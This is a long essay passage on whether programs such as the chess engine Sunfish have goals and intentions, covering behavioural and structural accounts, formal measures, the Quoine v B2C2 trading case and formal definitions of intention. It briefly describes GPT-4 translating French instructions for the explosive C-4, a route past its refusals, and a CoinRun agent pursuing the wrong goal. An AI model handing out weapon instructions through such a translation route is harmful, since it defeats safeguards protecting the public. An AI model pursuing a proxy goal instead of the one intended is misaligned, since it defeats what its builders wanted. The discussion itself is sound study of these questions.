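Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, argued that goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour. In Shimi's view, people want to know whether a system is goal-directed so that they can predict how safe and capable it will be, and both depend only on what the system does. If two systems could behave identically but differ in goal-directedness, knowing how goal-directed a system was would be a poor guide to its safety or capability.

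A critic pointed out that this doesn't follow, because a property that predicts behaviour can also be a cause of behaviour, located inside the system. For example, the amount of fuel in a car helps predict how far it will travel, but it isn't a fact about the car's movement. Shimi agreed with much of the criticism. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he denies having meant that only behaviour is useful for checking whether a system is goal-directed. He still claims that researchers need a clearer idea of how goal-directed systems behave, and that even a structural definition would have to limit what a system with the right structure could do. That seems right, but someone who thinks goals are inside the machine could accept both claims.

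Shimi still wanted to treat two systems with the same behaviour alike, which would make *Sunfish* and the imaginary book of its moves equally goal-directed. Another participant replied that the comparison is misleading, because no two generally intelligent systems of finite size could behave alike without doing basically the same thinking. The book is too large to compile, but it shows that the two views have different consequences.

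Yudkowsky and Soares take the behavioural side, at least in how they use the word "want". The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines wanting as reliable steering. *The Road to Wanting* contrasts a rock rolling downhill, which wants nothing in this sense, with an object that changes course whenever it is about to get stuck in a high ravine, and so always reaches the bottom of the mountain. Yudkowsky and Soares would begin to say that the second object behaves as if it wanted to get there.

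Behaviour can be hard to interpret even by this standard. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched digger wasps drag crickets to their burrows, leave them at the entrance and go inside to inspect. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, a wasp would drag it back and inspect the burrow again, and one did so forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this wasp seems more purposeful, but they admit that she may only have had slightly less rigid reflexes. No one can yet read a wasp's brain as they can read the code of *Sunfish*.

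The behavioural view seems to make goals too common, because it counts even a thermostat as having one. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that talk of thoughts and wants is legitimate only if it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Each time a thermostat switches on the heater, a metal strip has bent past a certain point, so the episodes already have a common cause, and saying that the thermostat wants the house warm adds nothing. The moves that *Sunfish* makes on its way to a win have much less in common as physical events, or as moves on the board, so the program would probably pass Bennett's test.

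### Goals as parts

Defenders of the structural view need to say what kind of part a goal is. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Mark Xu calls a system "mechanistically" goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. The goal should be a relatively compact part of the system, and the process should be able to achieve it in a broad range of environments. Xu leaves out concern for the distant future, which other accounts include, because a single number can determine how much a program discounts later results.

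Xu explains the difference between mechanism and behaviour by analogy with finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and either accept or reject it. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if any series of choices leads to acceptance.

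Suppose a machine should accept strings of 0s and 1s in which the twentieth symbol from the end is a 1. A nondeterministic machine can do this with 21 states. Each time it reads a 1, it can either keep scanning or start counting the symbols that follow, and it accepts if any such count reaches nineteen exactly when the string ends. A deterministic machine has only one possible move for each symbol, so it has to keep track of the last twenty symbols, which takes 2²⁰ states, or 1,048,576.

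Both machines accept exactly the same strings, so being nondeterministic can't be a fact about inputs and outputs alone. Xu calls a machine nondeterministic in its behaviour if the nondeterministic description of that behaviour is the simpler one, and nondeterministic in its mechanism if it works that way inside. The machine with a million states has the behaviour without the mechanism. In the same way, the book of moves would behave as if it had a goal while containing nothing but a list. (A commenter objected that nobody can actually build a nondeterministic mechanism. Programs that search for ways to reach a goal do exist, so this is a problem only for the analogy.)

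*Sunfish* fits Xu's description well. Its scores are compact, its search works in any position, and a programmer can change either without changing the other. If someone reverses the sign of every score but leaves the search looking for the highest one, the program will give pieces away and head for its own checkmate. This is good evidence that the scores contain the goal, if any single part does. It doesn't show whether the goal is to win or to get high scores, because Xu's account identifies which part contains the goal but not what that goal is.

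The structural view also excludes cases that many people would include. The thermostat has no separable goal, and neither does the habit of bringing the queen out early. The view may exclude some animals too. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, interpret a study of mouse brain activity by El-Gaby and colleagues as showing that the mice represented their progress through a task and didn't need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. If that is right, someone searching a mouse's brain for a compact description of the reward might find nothing, even if the mouse was very good at reaching the reward.

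Xu conjectures that the two accounts will agree about advanced systems, because a system that behaves as if it has a sufficiently complicated goal across sufficiently diverse environments will also represent that goal and search for ways to achieve it. Xu treats this as open and asks whether a large collection of rules of thumb could reliably achieve complicated goals instead.

Xu gives the example of two maze-solvers that behave the same, though one uses good rules of thumb and the other searches systematically. Shimi replied in a comment that they wouldn't behave identically in every maze. They might match in all the mazes used to train and test them, but the rules of thumb would presumably fail in some unusual maze. If so, the internal difference affects what the systems do in new situations, and even someone who cares only about behaviour has a reason to look inside.

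*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition by Kenton and colleagues, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if it were aware that its decisions affected the world in a different way. A thermostat is not an agent by this definition. If an electrician swapped the wires so that the heater's switch started the air conditioner, the thermostat would keep cooling a cold house.

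With source code, a programmer can try this on a chess program by changing the rule for how knights move in the part of *Sunfish* that generates moves. The search would then find threats and checkmates that use the new knight, while the book of moves would keep giving the old moves, many of them now illegal. *Sunfish* and the book have the same policy under the ordinary rules, but only *Sunfish* adapts when the rules change. A supporter of the behavioural view can count this as behaviour, but it appears only when someone opens the program and edits it.

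### Agent or device?

If goals are patterns, it should be possible to calculate how strong a pattern is. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a comparison between two explanations of the same behaviour. One treats the system as a device and describes directly how it responds to each input. The other treats it as an agent and says what it is trying to achieve. If D is the probability of the observed behaviour on the device explanation and A is its probability on the agent explanation, and both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives:

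P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

The test case is an object that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In this experiment, a device chooses its direction based on what is in front of it and which way it last moved, while an agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes.

Suppose the object moves right ten times along an empty corridor, and only the magenta balloon is in that direction. The device explanation starts with all four directions equally likely. After n moves to the right in the same circumstances, the probability of the next move also being to the right is (n + 1)/(n + 4). The probability of all ten moves is 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13, or 1/286.

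Under the agent explanation, the four balloons are equally likely to be the goal at the start, and the rate of mistakes is unknown. After n moves towards the right balloon, the probability of another such move is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the probability of all ten is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1/11. The chance that this balloon was the goal is one in four, so A is about 1/44. The probability that the object is an agent is then (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286), or about 87 per cent.

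Orseau and colleagues tried longer paths. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of A and D, so the explanation with the lower number fits better.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
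| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, which means the path is about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The slow route to the blue balloon is still classified as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. The path with a change of target is classified as an agent's only if the calculation allows goals to change. If it doesn't, the score for the agent explanation rises to 92.14 and the device explanation is better.

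The result also depends on the observer. Anyone can turn a description of an agent into a description of a device by adding a general program that finds the best action for a given goal. That program has a fixed length, so if only length counts, the device explanation can never be much worse. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also counting computing time and allowing for what the observer already knows and can compute. They call the resulting probability subjective.

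On this measure, reading the code of *Sunfish* could change the answer from agent to device, although the program hasn't changed. An opponent who hasn't seen the code will do best with the agent explanation, but someone with the code and a fast computer already has an exact description of the program as a device and can use it to predict every move.

### How much does the goal predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how well a particular goal predicts a system's behaviour. They start with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and work out how a system pursuing high utility would behave at every level of competence. For a single decision, such a system chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × U), where U is the action's expected utility and β represents competence. When β is zero, the system chooses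 at random, and as β increases, it chooses the best action more reliably.

Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares this prediction with a random guess among n actions:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log P_β(action) − log(1/n)]

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese on its left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best value of β makes the predicted probability of going towards the cheese 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess between two directions gives log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

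A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19. Because β can be negative, the measure scores reliably missing a target as highly as reliably hitting it. MacDermott and colleagues say one could give such cases a minus sign, which would mean assuming that systems don't aim at what they reliably avoid.

They also tested the measure on a grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the system towards it. Scores fell as the system's moves became more random. They also fell when the target area was larger, because more ways of moving would reach it, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. But the score stayed high when the calculation used whichever goal best predicted the system's movements. The system always went to the nearest part of the target area, so a narrower goal predicted its movements better than the goal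 it had been built to achieve.

MEG depends heavily on which outcomes one considers. If the outcomes are a system's own actions, any system that never chooses at random gets the maximum MEG, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would therefore be uninformative. For *Sunfish*, the goal of choosing the move with the best score at the current depth would get the maximum MEG if no moves tied, which is log 31, or about 3.4, in a position with 31 legal moves. The goal of winning would get less, since *Sunfish* sometimes makes moves that a good player wouldn't. The difference doesn't support the view that the program is after high scores, because that goal only restates the procedure.

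One of their theorems applies to the same dispute. If all the influence of a system's decisions on a later outcome passes through some earlier state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. A chess move affects the result only through the positions that follow it, so MEG could never show that *Sunfish* was more goal-directed towards wins than towards positions of some kind. But those positions might be valuable because they are likely to lead to wins, so the theorem doesn't support either reader's view over the other.

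Both measures use the source code only to produce behaviour, which MacDermott and colleagues regard as a weakness. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them to separate parts of their environment. Someone who understood the mechanism might be able to tell which outcomes the system was aiming at and predict whether it would still aim at them elsewhere. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues thought that methods for reading neural networks were not yet good enough, but they planned to try MEG on networks' internal activity.

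### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no objective measure is possible. In one example, they remove the cheese from the grid. The mouse may still want cheese, but every path is now equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the goal. They infer that the definition is too permissive, since any agent counts as directed towards anything it can't affect.

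MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system's MEG is always zero for outcomes it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard know this, and reply that zero is also the highest score possible in a grid without cheese, so every mouse there is as goal-directed as possible. This reply seems weak, because every mouse gets the same score as one that moves at random. The natural conclusion is that the grid provides no evidence about what the mouse wants. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't mean it is absent.

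The example shows that a score belongs to a system in a particular environment. If *Sunfish* has only one legal move, its MEG for that move is zero, because log 1 is zero. On the next turn its MEG may be positive again, although the code has not changed. Someone who thinks the program was trying to win all along must be relying either on the mechanism or on what it would have done in other positions.

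Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of granularity is harder to avoid. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or cheese now but not later. We can add a condition to any goal, and the behaviour will often fit the goal with or without that condition. Someone who wins a tennis match may have wanted only to win, or to win within a certain time.

Source code helps identify a program's goals. If a chess program prefers quick wins because it subtracts points for slower mates, a reader can see that subtraction in the code. If no part of the program stores the opponent's name, beating one particular person isn't part of any goal that the program represents. A reader can't check every possible condition on a goal, but can rule out very many by checking what information the program has.

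They next argue that goals depend partly on the environment. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. An astronaut on the way to the Evening Star is on the way to Venus, even if she doesn't know that they are the same. In both cases, describing only what is inside the head leaves out part of the goal. *Sunfish* is similar if its numbers are about chess only because people connect them to a chessboard. But the environment doesn't always settle what the goal is. If someone put yellow plastic in the grid and the mouse ran to it, people could reasonably disagree about whether it had made a mistake or found what it wanted.

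Other agents cause a further difficulty. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical. Minimax avoids the problem by assuming the opponent always makes its best reply.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's view, a measurement shows only how well a chosen model fits a system. The observer does choose the model with both measures, but people who agree on the outcomes, the utilities and the environment will all calculate 0.19 for the mouse. A car's speed also depends on the frame of reference, yet it isn't a matter of taste. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has such rules for goals.

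### Can a classifier read a goal from weights?

If structural accounts are right, a goal should leave some trace in the mechanism. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this on up to 1,000 small neural networks, each trained on one of two artificial tasks. Both tasks involved telling two clouds of points apart, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights, and neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that goals are "not directly encoded" in networks, because so many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal, though they acknowledge that the result might be due to the type of classifier.

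The result doesn't support such a general conclusion. The weights determine everything these networks do, so an investigator could run each network on points from both tasks and see which points it sorted correctly. If it succeeded at only one task, the weights contained the answer and the classifiers failed to extract it. If it succeeded equally well at both, it had learned to solve both, and there was no difference in ability for the classifiers to find.

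A classifier could miss information that is present in a network's weights. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, and answer "right" if the result is positive and "left" if it is negative. Suppose one task requires a × b to be positive and another requires it to be negative. Networks trained on the first task might have the weights (2, 3) or (−2, −3), and networks trained on the second might have (2, −3) or (−2, 3). No straight line separates the two tasks when these pairs are plotted as points, so a linear classifier can't learn the difference. Someone who understands the network can tell the tasks apart by multiplying the weights.

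A non-linear classifier could learn this rule for two weights, but larger networks are harder. In a network with ten units in its middle layer, reordering the units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, and a thousand examples cover very few of them. Gabriel Eilertsen and colleagues had more success in *Classifying the Classifier* (2020), using the weights of about 16,000 larger networks. Their classifiers could often identify details of how a network was trained, including which set of images it learned from.

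It is also doubtful whether the networks in Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment had goals. Each one received a point and returned a label, without choosing between actions or steering towards anything. They had a training objective, but so does any trained network, including one that predicts tomorrow's temperature. They would not have goals under Xu's definition or under Yudkowsky and Soares's, so failing to find goals in them is weak evidence about whether goals can be found in systems that have them.

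The experiment does support the narrower claim that training a classifier on raw weights is an unreliable way to find out what a network has learned. Rajcic and Søgaard are also right that different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. An investigator who has learned to recognise a goal in *Sunfish* as a set of tables that a search uses can't expect to find anything similar in a thermostat or a mouse.

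## Do the intentions in a program belong to the machine or to its author?

Someone who finds a goal in the code of *Sunfish* can still ask whether it belongs to the program or to the programmer who put it there. The same question arose about Deep Blue in 1996, when its team declined Kasparov's draw offer and the machine chose the moves that followed. On one view, those moves expressed the team's intentions, because a program has none of its own. If so, the best way to find out what a program is trying to do is to ask its programmer, and the code is only evidence of what the programmer had in mind.

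### The exchange in *Science*

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He conceded that people might eventually understand any machine they could build. But a machine can act much faster than its makers can follow, so they may not understand what it is doing until it is too late to stop it.

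One of Wiener's examples was a program that learned to play checkers. Its programmer chose the factors it considered, such as the number of pieces on each side and how freely they could move, but the program adjusted their weights itself. From time to time it stopped playing and worked out which weights best separated the games it had won from those it had lost or drawn. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such techniques leave designers without an effective understanding of a machine's "real tactical intentions".

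Wiener also worried about machines that do exactly what people tell them. If engineers program a bottle factory for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that learned from a war game might win on points even though the country did not survive. He advised people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

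Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program at IBM that could learn, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage reprinted on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "does not possess a will" and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, except when it malfunctions. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

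Samuel's claim is easiest to test on a simplified version of such a program. Suppose it gives a position 1 point for each piece it is ahead and 0.1 for each extra available move. One move will win a piece but leave the program with four fewer available moves, for a score of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Another changes neither number and scores zero, so the program takes the piece. After more practice, it raises the weight of an available move to 0.3. The first move now scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the program chooses the other move.

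Samuel could call this preference for mobility a subsidiary intention. He wanted the program to win, he wrote the rule for changing the weights, and the rule produced a weight of 0.3. Someone reading the code could confirm all of this except that weight, which also depends on the games the program has played. But Samuel might not have known the weight, and he might have advised going after the piece. He intended the program to find good weights, whatever they turned out to be, but it doesn't follow that he intended it to keep its pieces mobile in this position.

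People also derive intentions from each other's instructions. A client may tell a lawyer to win a case by any legal means, and the lawyer may then decide not to call a certain witness. That decision serves the client's wishes, but it is still the lawyer's, and the client may know nothing about it. Samuel would presumably answer that a lawyer has a will and a machine doesn't. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. His conclusion therefore depends on a view about people that nothing in a checkers program could confirm. Someone who thinks that people are mechanisms but still have intentions has no reason to accept his conclusion.

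The bottle factory fits part of Samuel's argument, because it makes too many bottles only if someone has programmed it to. But its owner wanted it to make money. If a machine's intentions are those its programmer "specified in advance", they can differ from what the programmer wanted even when the machine works perfectly.

Samuel did not change his mind about the danger. Commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's later fears "an almost paranoid obsession" and "largely unjustified". He quoted Wiener as saying in 1952 that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will, so Wiener had once held a view quite close to Samuel's. But the bottle factory can bankrupt its owner whether the intentions belong to the machine or to its author, so how dangerous a machine is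 doesn't depend on whose intentions it has.

### What the engineers wanted and what Deep Blue steered

Yudkowsky and Soares separate the aims of Deep Blue's engineers from those of the machine in a note to *The Road to Wanting*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. The engineers wanted to beat Kasparov to gain scientific fame, win promotion at IBM and advance knowledge. Deep Blue searched through possible moves and "steered the chessboard". Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would be a confusion to think the engineers were searching the moves themselves or that Deep Blue wanted the engineers to become famous.

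We can distinguish the engineers' intentions from Deep Blue's because the engineers chose between designs, while Deep Blue chose between moves. Someone with the code could confirm that its search compared chess positions and contained nothing about getting promoted at IBM, so it would be wrong to attribute all of the engineers' aims to the machine.

Samuel could reply that the engineers also wanted to win the games, as a means to fame, and that steering the board was a subsidiary intention derived from theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that the machine's aim came from the engineers. But they use "want" to mean reliable steering, and Deep Blue did the steering during a game. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an aim belongs to the machine that acts on it or to the people who supplied it.

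### A sale at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose state of mind mattered after a program sold a cryptocurrency for about 250 times its market price. B2C2, a trading firm, used the program to place offers to buy and sell currencies on an exchange run by another company, Quoine. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had designed the program almost by himself.

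The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It couldn't run without orders, so Boonen gave it a default price, known as a "deep price". For sales of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, the default was 10 bitcoin per ether.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which by Quoine's estimate did about 98 per cent of the market-making on the exchange. The program stopped placing orders. Six days later, so few orders were left that the exchange calculated two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Boonen's program, which had too few orders to work from, was offering ether at or just below its default price. The customers' accounts paid about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have cost about 12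 bitcoin at the market rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine relied partly on the law of unilateral mistake, which lets a court set aside a contract if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew, or in some circumstances should have known, about the mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

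At the trial, the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) heard from experts who had studied B2C2's code. Quoine's expert thought parts of it showed an intention to take advantage of other people's errors. The judge let the experts explain how the software worked, but said it was for him to decide, on all the evidence, what its writer had intended. This seems right, because a default of 10 could have been meant as either a safeguard or a trap. Boonen had first set the default at a very high number, then lowered it to 50 and then to 10, and the judge accepted that he had legitimate reasons for doing so.

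The judge ruled that, for a deterministic program, the relevant state of mind was the programmer's when he wrote the part in question. He contrasted the program with a kitchen blender. With a blender, the relevant intention is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on, but with a robot or a trading program, it is that of the person who made it work as it does. Boonen had known that the program might offer ether at the default price, but he had thought a sale unlikely and had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2. The judge called this opportunistic but not sinister, and ruled against Quoine.

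On appeal, four of the five judges agreed that Quoine had broken its contract, but they also considered what Boonen learned after writing the code, up to the moment of the trades, because a programmer might discover someone's mistake later and leave the program running to exploit it. They asked whether he had set the default price when he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he had tried to take advantage of such a mistake. They found that he had done neither.

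The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought this test was almost impossible to meet. Boonen would have needed either to foresee these particular trades or to believe that no sale at that price could happen except by mistake. Mance preferred to ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen himself emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" when he saw the trades the next morning. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority replied that both sides had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not reserved a right to review the results.

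Neither approach required the judges to say what the program intended. The majority examined Boonen's state of mind, although the trial judge had found that he never thought in any detail about how such a sale might happen. That was enough to decide that he hadn't set a trap, but it doesn't give the sale itself a purpose. Mance relied on what an observer would have thought, though nobody was watching. The ruling was also mainly about knowledge for the purposes of contract law, so it is weak evidence about whether a program can have its own intentions.

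The judges limited their rule to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for cases where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". The Court of Appeal added that Boonen's program couldn't develop its own responses to varying conditions. But a program can be deterministic and still develop its own responses. A checkers program like Samuel's could learn the same weights every time it started from the same state and played the same games, even though nobody had chosen those weights. The judges did not say whether the programmer's state of mind would settle a case about such a program.

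### A test for intention

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply it to people and programs alike. Joseph Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper with Max Kleiman-Weiner, starts from a simple idea. You intended an outcome if you would not have acted as you did had your action made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the definition. In its simplest form, an agent that chose action a over an alternative a′ intended outcome o if:

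value of a ≤ value of a′ when o is guaranteed

"Value" here means expected utility, the average of how much the agent values each possible result, weighted by how likely the agent thinks that result is.

In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the payment at 100, the loss of the garage at −40, and the loss of Alice's car at −5, because he feels bad about it. Setting the fire is then worth 100 − 40 − 5 = 55 to him, and doing nothing is worth zero.

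| Outcome guaranteed | Value of setting the fire | Value of doing nothing | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 0 | |
| Insurance payment | 55 | 100 | Yes |
| Garage burns down | 55 | 55 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 55 | −5 | No |

If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to set the fire, so he intended to get the payment. If lightning were going to burn down the garage, he would get the same payment and suffer the same losses without setting the fire. He therefore intended the garage to burn as a means to the payment, although he would rather have kept it. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still set the fire, so its destruction was a side effect. The law sometimes counts nearly certain side effects as intended, under the name "indirect intent", but this test does not.

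The simple test fails when someone has several reasons, each sufficient alone. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill two people. Each death is worth 50 to him, and going to jail would cost him 200. If he puts the chance of jail at one in ten, planting the bomb is worth 50 + 50 − 20 = 80. If one victim were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so he would still plant the bomb, and the simple test implies that he intended neither death. The full definition therefore also considers sets of outcomes. If both deaths were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 100, more than planting the bomb is worth, so he intended both. A set counts only if no smaller part of it would be enough, which excludes side effects. Guaranteeing both the insurance payment and the loss of Alice's car would stop Bob, but so would guaranteeing the payment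 alone, so the loss of the car doesn't count as intended.

Ward and colleagues add that an agent can intend an outcome only when it believes its choice makes a difference to that outcome. Their example is a program that recommends videos to keep people watching. If a user falls asleep with the app on, the app keeps playing whatever the program recommends, so the program does not intend the videos to keep playing. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, this is the only case in which the program intends the user to watch, because it is the best outcome for the program.

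The result also depends on which alternatives one considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000, worth 5 to him, and impresses his girlfriend, worth 3. The effort subtracts 1, so the job is worth 7. Compared with not working, he intended both benefits, since having both without working would be worth 8 and having only one would be worth less than 7. But suppose people expected him to take another job with the same pay, which would please his parents, worth 2. If his girlfriend were going to be impressed anyway, that job would be worth 5 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 9. Compared with that job, he intended only to impress her.

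Applying this test requires knowing what the agent could have done instead, what it believed its actions would cause, and how much it valued the results. The judge in Singapore had to work out similar facts about Boonen, mostly from testimony. The two readers of *Sunfish* can inspect its code, but they disagree about whether its scoring tables contain beliefs or values. Under the test, the program intended to reach high scores for their own sake if it values them. If it instead values winning, and its scores are estimates of who will win, then it intended to win and sought high scores as a means.

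Ward and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't require access to the system's beliefs or values. In this version, an investigator guarantees the outcome and observes whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for a system that acts optimally however its surroundings change and that changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

Ward and colleagues apply this version to a program trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the program didn't intend to get the coin, although its builders wanted it to. A second program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when it could get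 the coin at once, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They acknowledge that the experiment shows only that the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for the first program's behaviour. Testing every combination of outcomes would be impractical.

This version of the test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it. It seems more likely that the added sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for.

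*Sunfish* is harder to test in this way than the CoinRun programs. If its opponent secretly agreed to resign after the next move, the program would still search for the best move. Kasparov would too if nobody told him, but *Sunfish* has no way to receive the news. An investigator could edit the code to score every possible move as checkmate, which would leave the program no basis for choosing among them. But one reader would describe this as guaranteeing a win and the other as guaranteeing a high score, so the experiment wouldn't settle their dispute.

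### Bugs, and programs that nobody wrote

Samuel made an exception for malfunctions, but a bug like the one behind Deep Blue's rook move is part of the program that its engineers wrote. We can tell from their intentions that the move was a mistake, but not what, if anything, the machine was trying to achieve with it.

Quoine's chief technical officer, Mario Lozada, faced this problem when he testified in the Singapore International Commercial Court. A lawyer asked whether Quoine's exchange had matched the orders "as designed", and Lozada asked whether that meant "as intended". The exchange had transferred bitcoin that the two customers didn't have, because nobody had written code to check for this, and Lozada blamed poor design. Quoine's programmers had intended the exchange to close risky positions, and it did. But they hadn't considered payments with bitcoin that didn't exist, so they couldn't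 have said what such a transfer was for.

Some things that seem to have aims have no author. Yudkowsky and Soares note on the If Anyone Builds It website that natural selection favoured genes for biochemical processes that kept organisms alive in the past but can kill them in a new environment. Nobody intended either result. If every intention had to come from a designer, neither a wasp dragging a cricket to her burrow nor a person could have any. Samuel avoids this conclusion for people by saying they have a will, but that leaves him without a general account of where intentions come from.

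A program could also lack an author. Suppose a computer generated random programs, discarded those that lost at chess, and eventually produced the same 131 lines as *Sunfish*. The person who started the search might have wanted a strong player, but would have had no intentions about any particular line. On Samuel's view the two copies could have different intentions, although the same code would determine their moves. A reader with only the two files could not tell which one a person had written.

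## What can still be read when the program was learned instead of written?

If a computer generated a copy of *Sunfish* at random, the copy would have no author, but anyone could still read it. The strongest real chess programs contain a part that nobody wrote and that is very hard to read. Which part this is determines what a reader can still find out about the program's goal.

### Five systems, from code to weights

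In this table, "code" means that a reader can find the answer in instructions people wrote, and "weights" means that the answer depends on numbers set by training.

| System | What counts as a win | Which lines to examine | How good a position is | Claim that loses its line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical engine | Code | Code | Code | None |
| Stockfish today | Code | Code | Weights and a little code | "It wants to keep its pawns together" |
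| AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero | Code | Code and weights | Weights | "It would rather win sooner" |
| Chess network without search | Weights, if anywhere | Weights, if anywhere | Weights | "It made this move to reach that checkmate" |
| Language model | Weights, if anywhere | Weights, if anywhere | Weights, if anywhere | "It is playing chess" |

In a classical engine such as Ethereal, the claim that the program avoids isolated pawns refers to a penalty in the code. No specific line corresponds to the broader claim that the program is trying to win, which is why the two readers of *Sunfish* could disagree.

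Stockfish's evaluation was also entirely hand-written until 6 August 2020, when its developers added a small neural network known as NNUE. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that experts handcrafted the chess concepts in the old evaluation, while the network learned from millions of positions and their scores. In a test of 60,000 games, the new version won 24,193 and lost 8,543.

The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for almost three more years and removed it on 11 July 2023. According to the note on the change, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the old evaluation made up roughly 25 per cent of the code, and removing it weakened the engine by about two rating points. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first official version without it. The Chess Programming Wiki dates the removal to version 16, but that version came out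 eleven days before the change.

In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a forum discussion, a developer of the related program ShashChess objected to the change, calling the network a black box that combines thousands of unknown factors with unknown weights. The developer wrote that the old evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched human thinking, and that one could switch each of them on or off. Anyone can in fact download the network's weights, but nobody has written down what each one is for.

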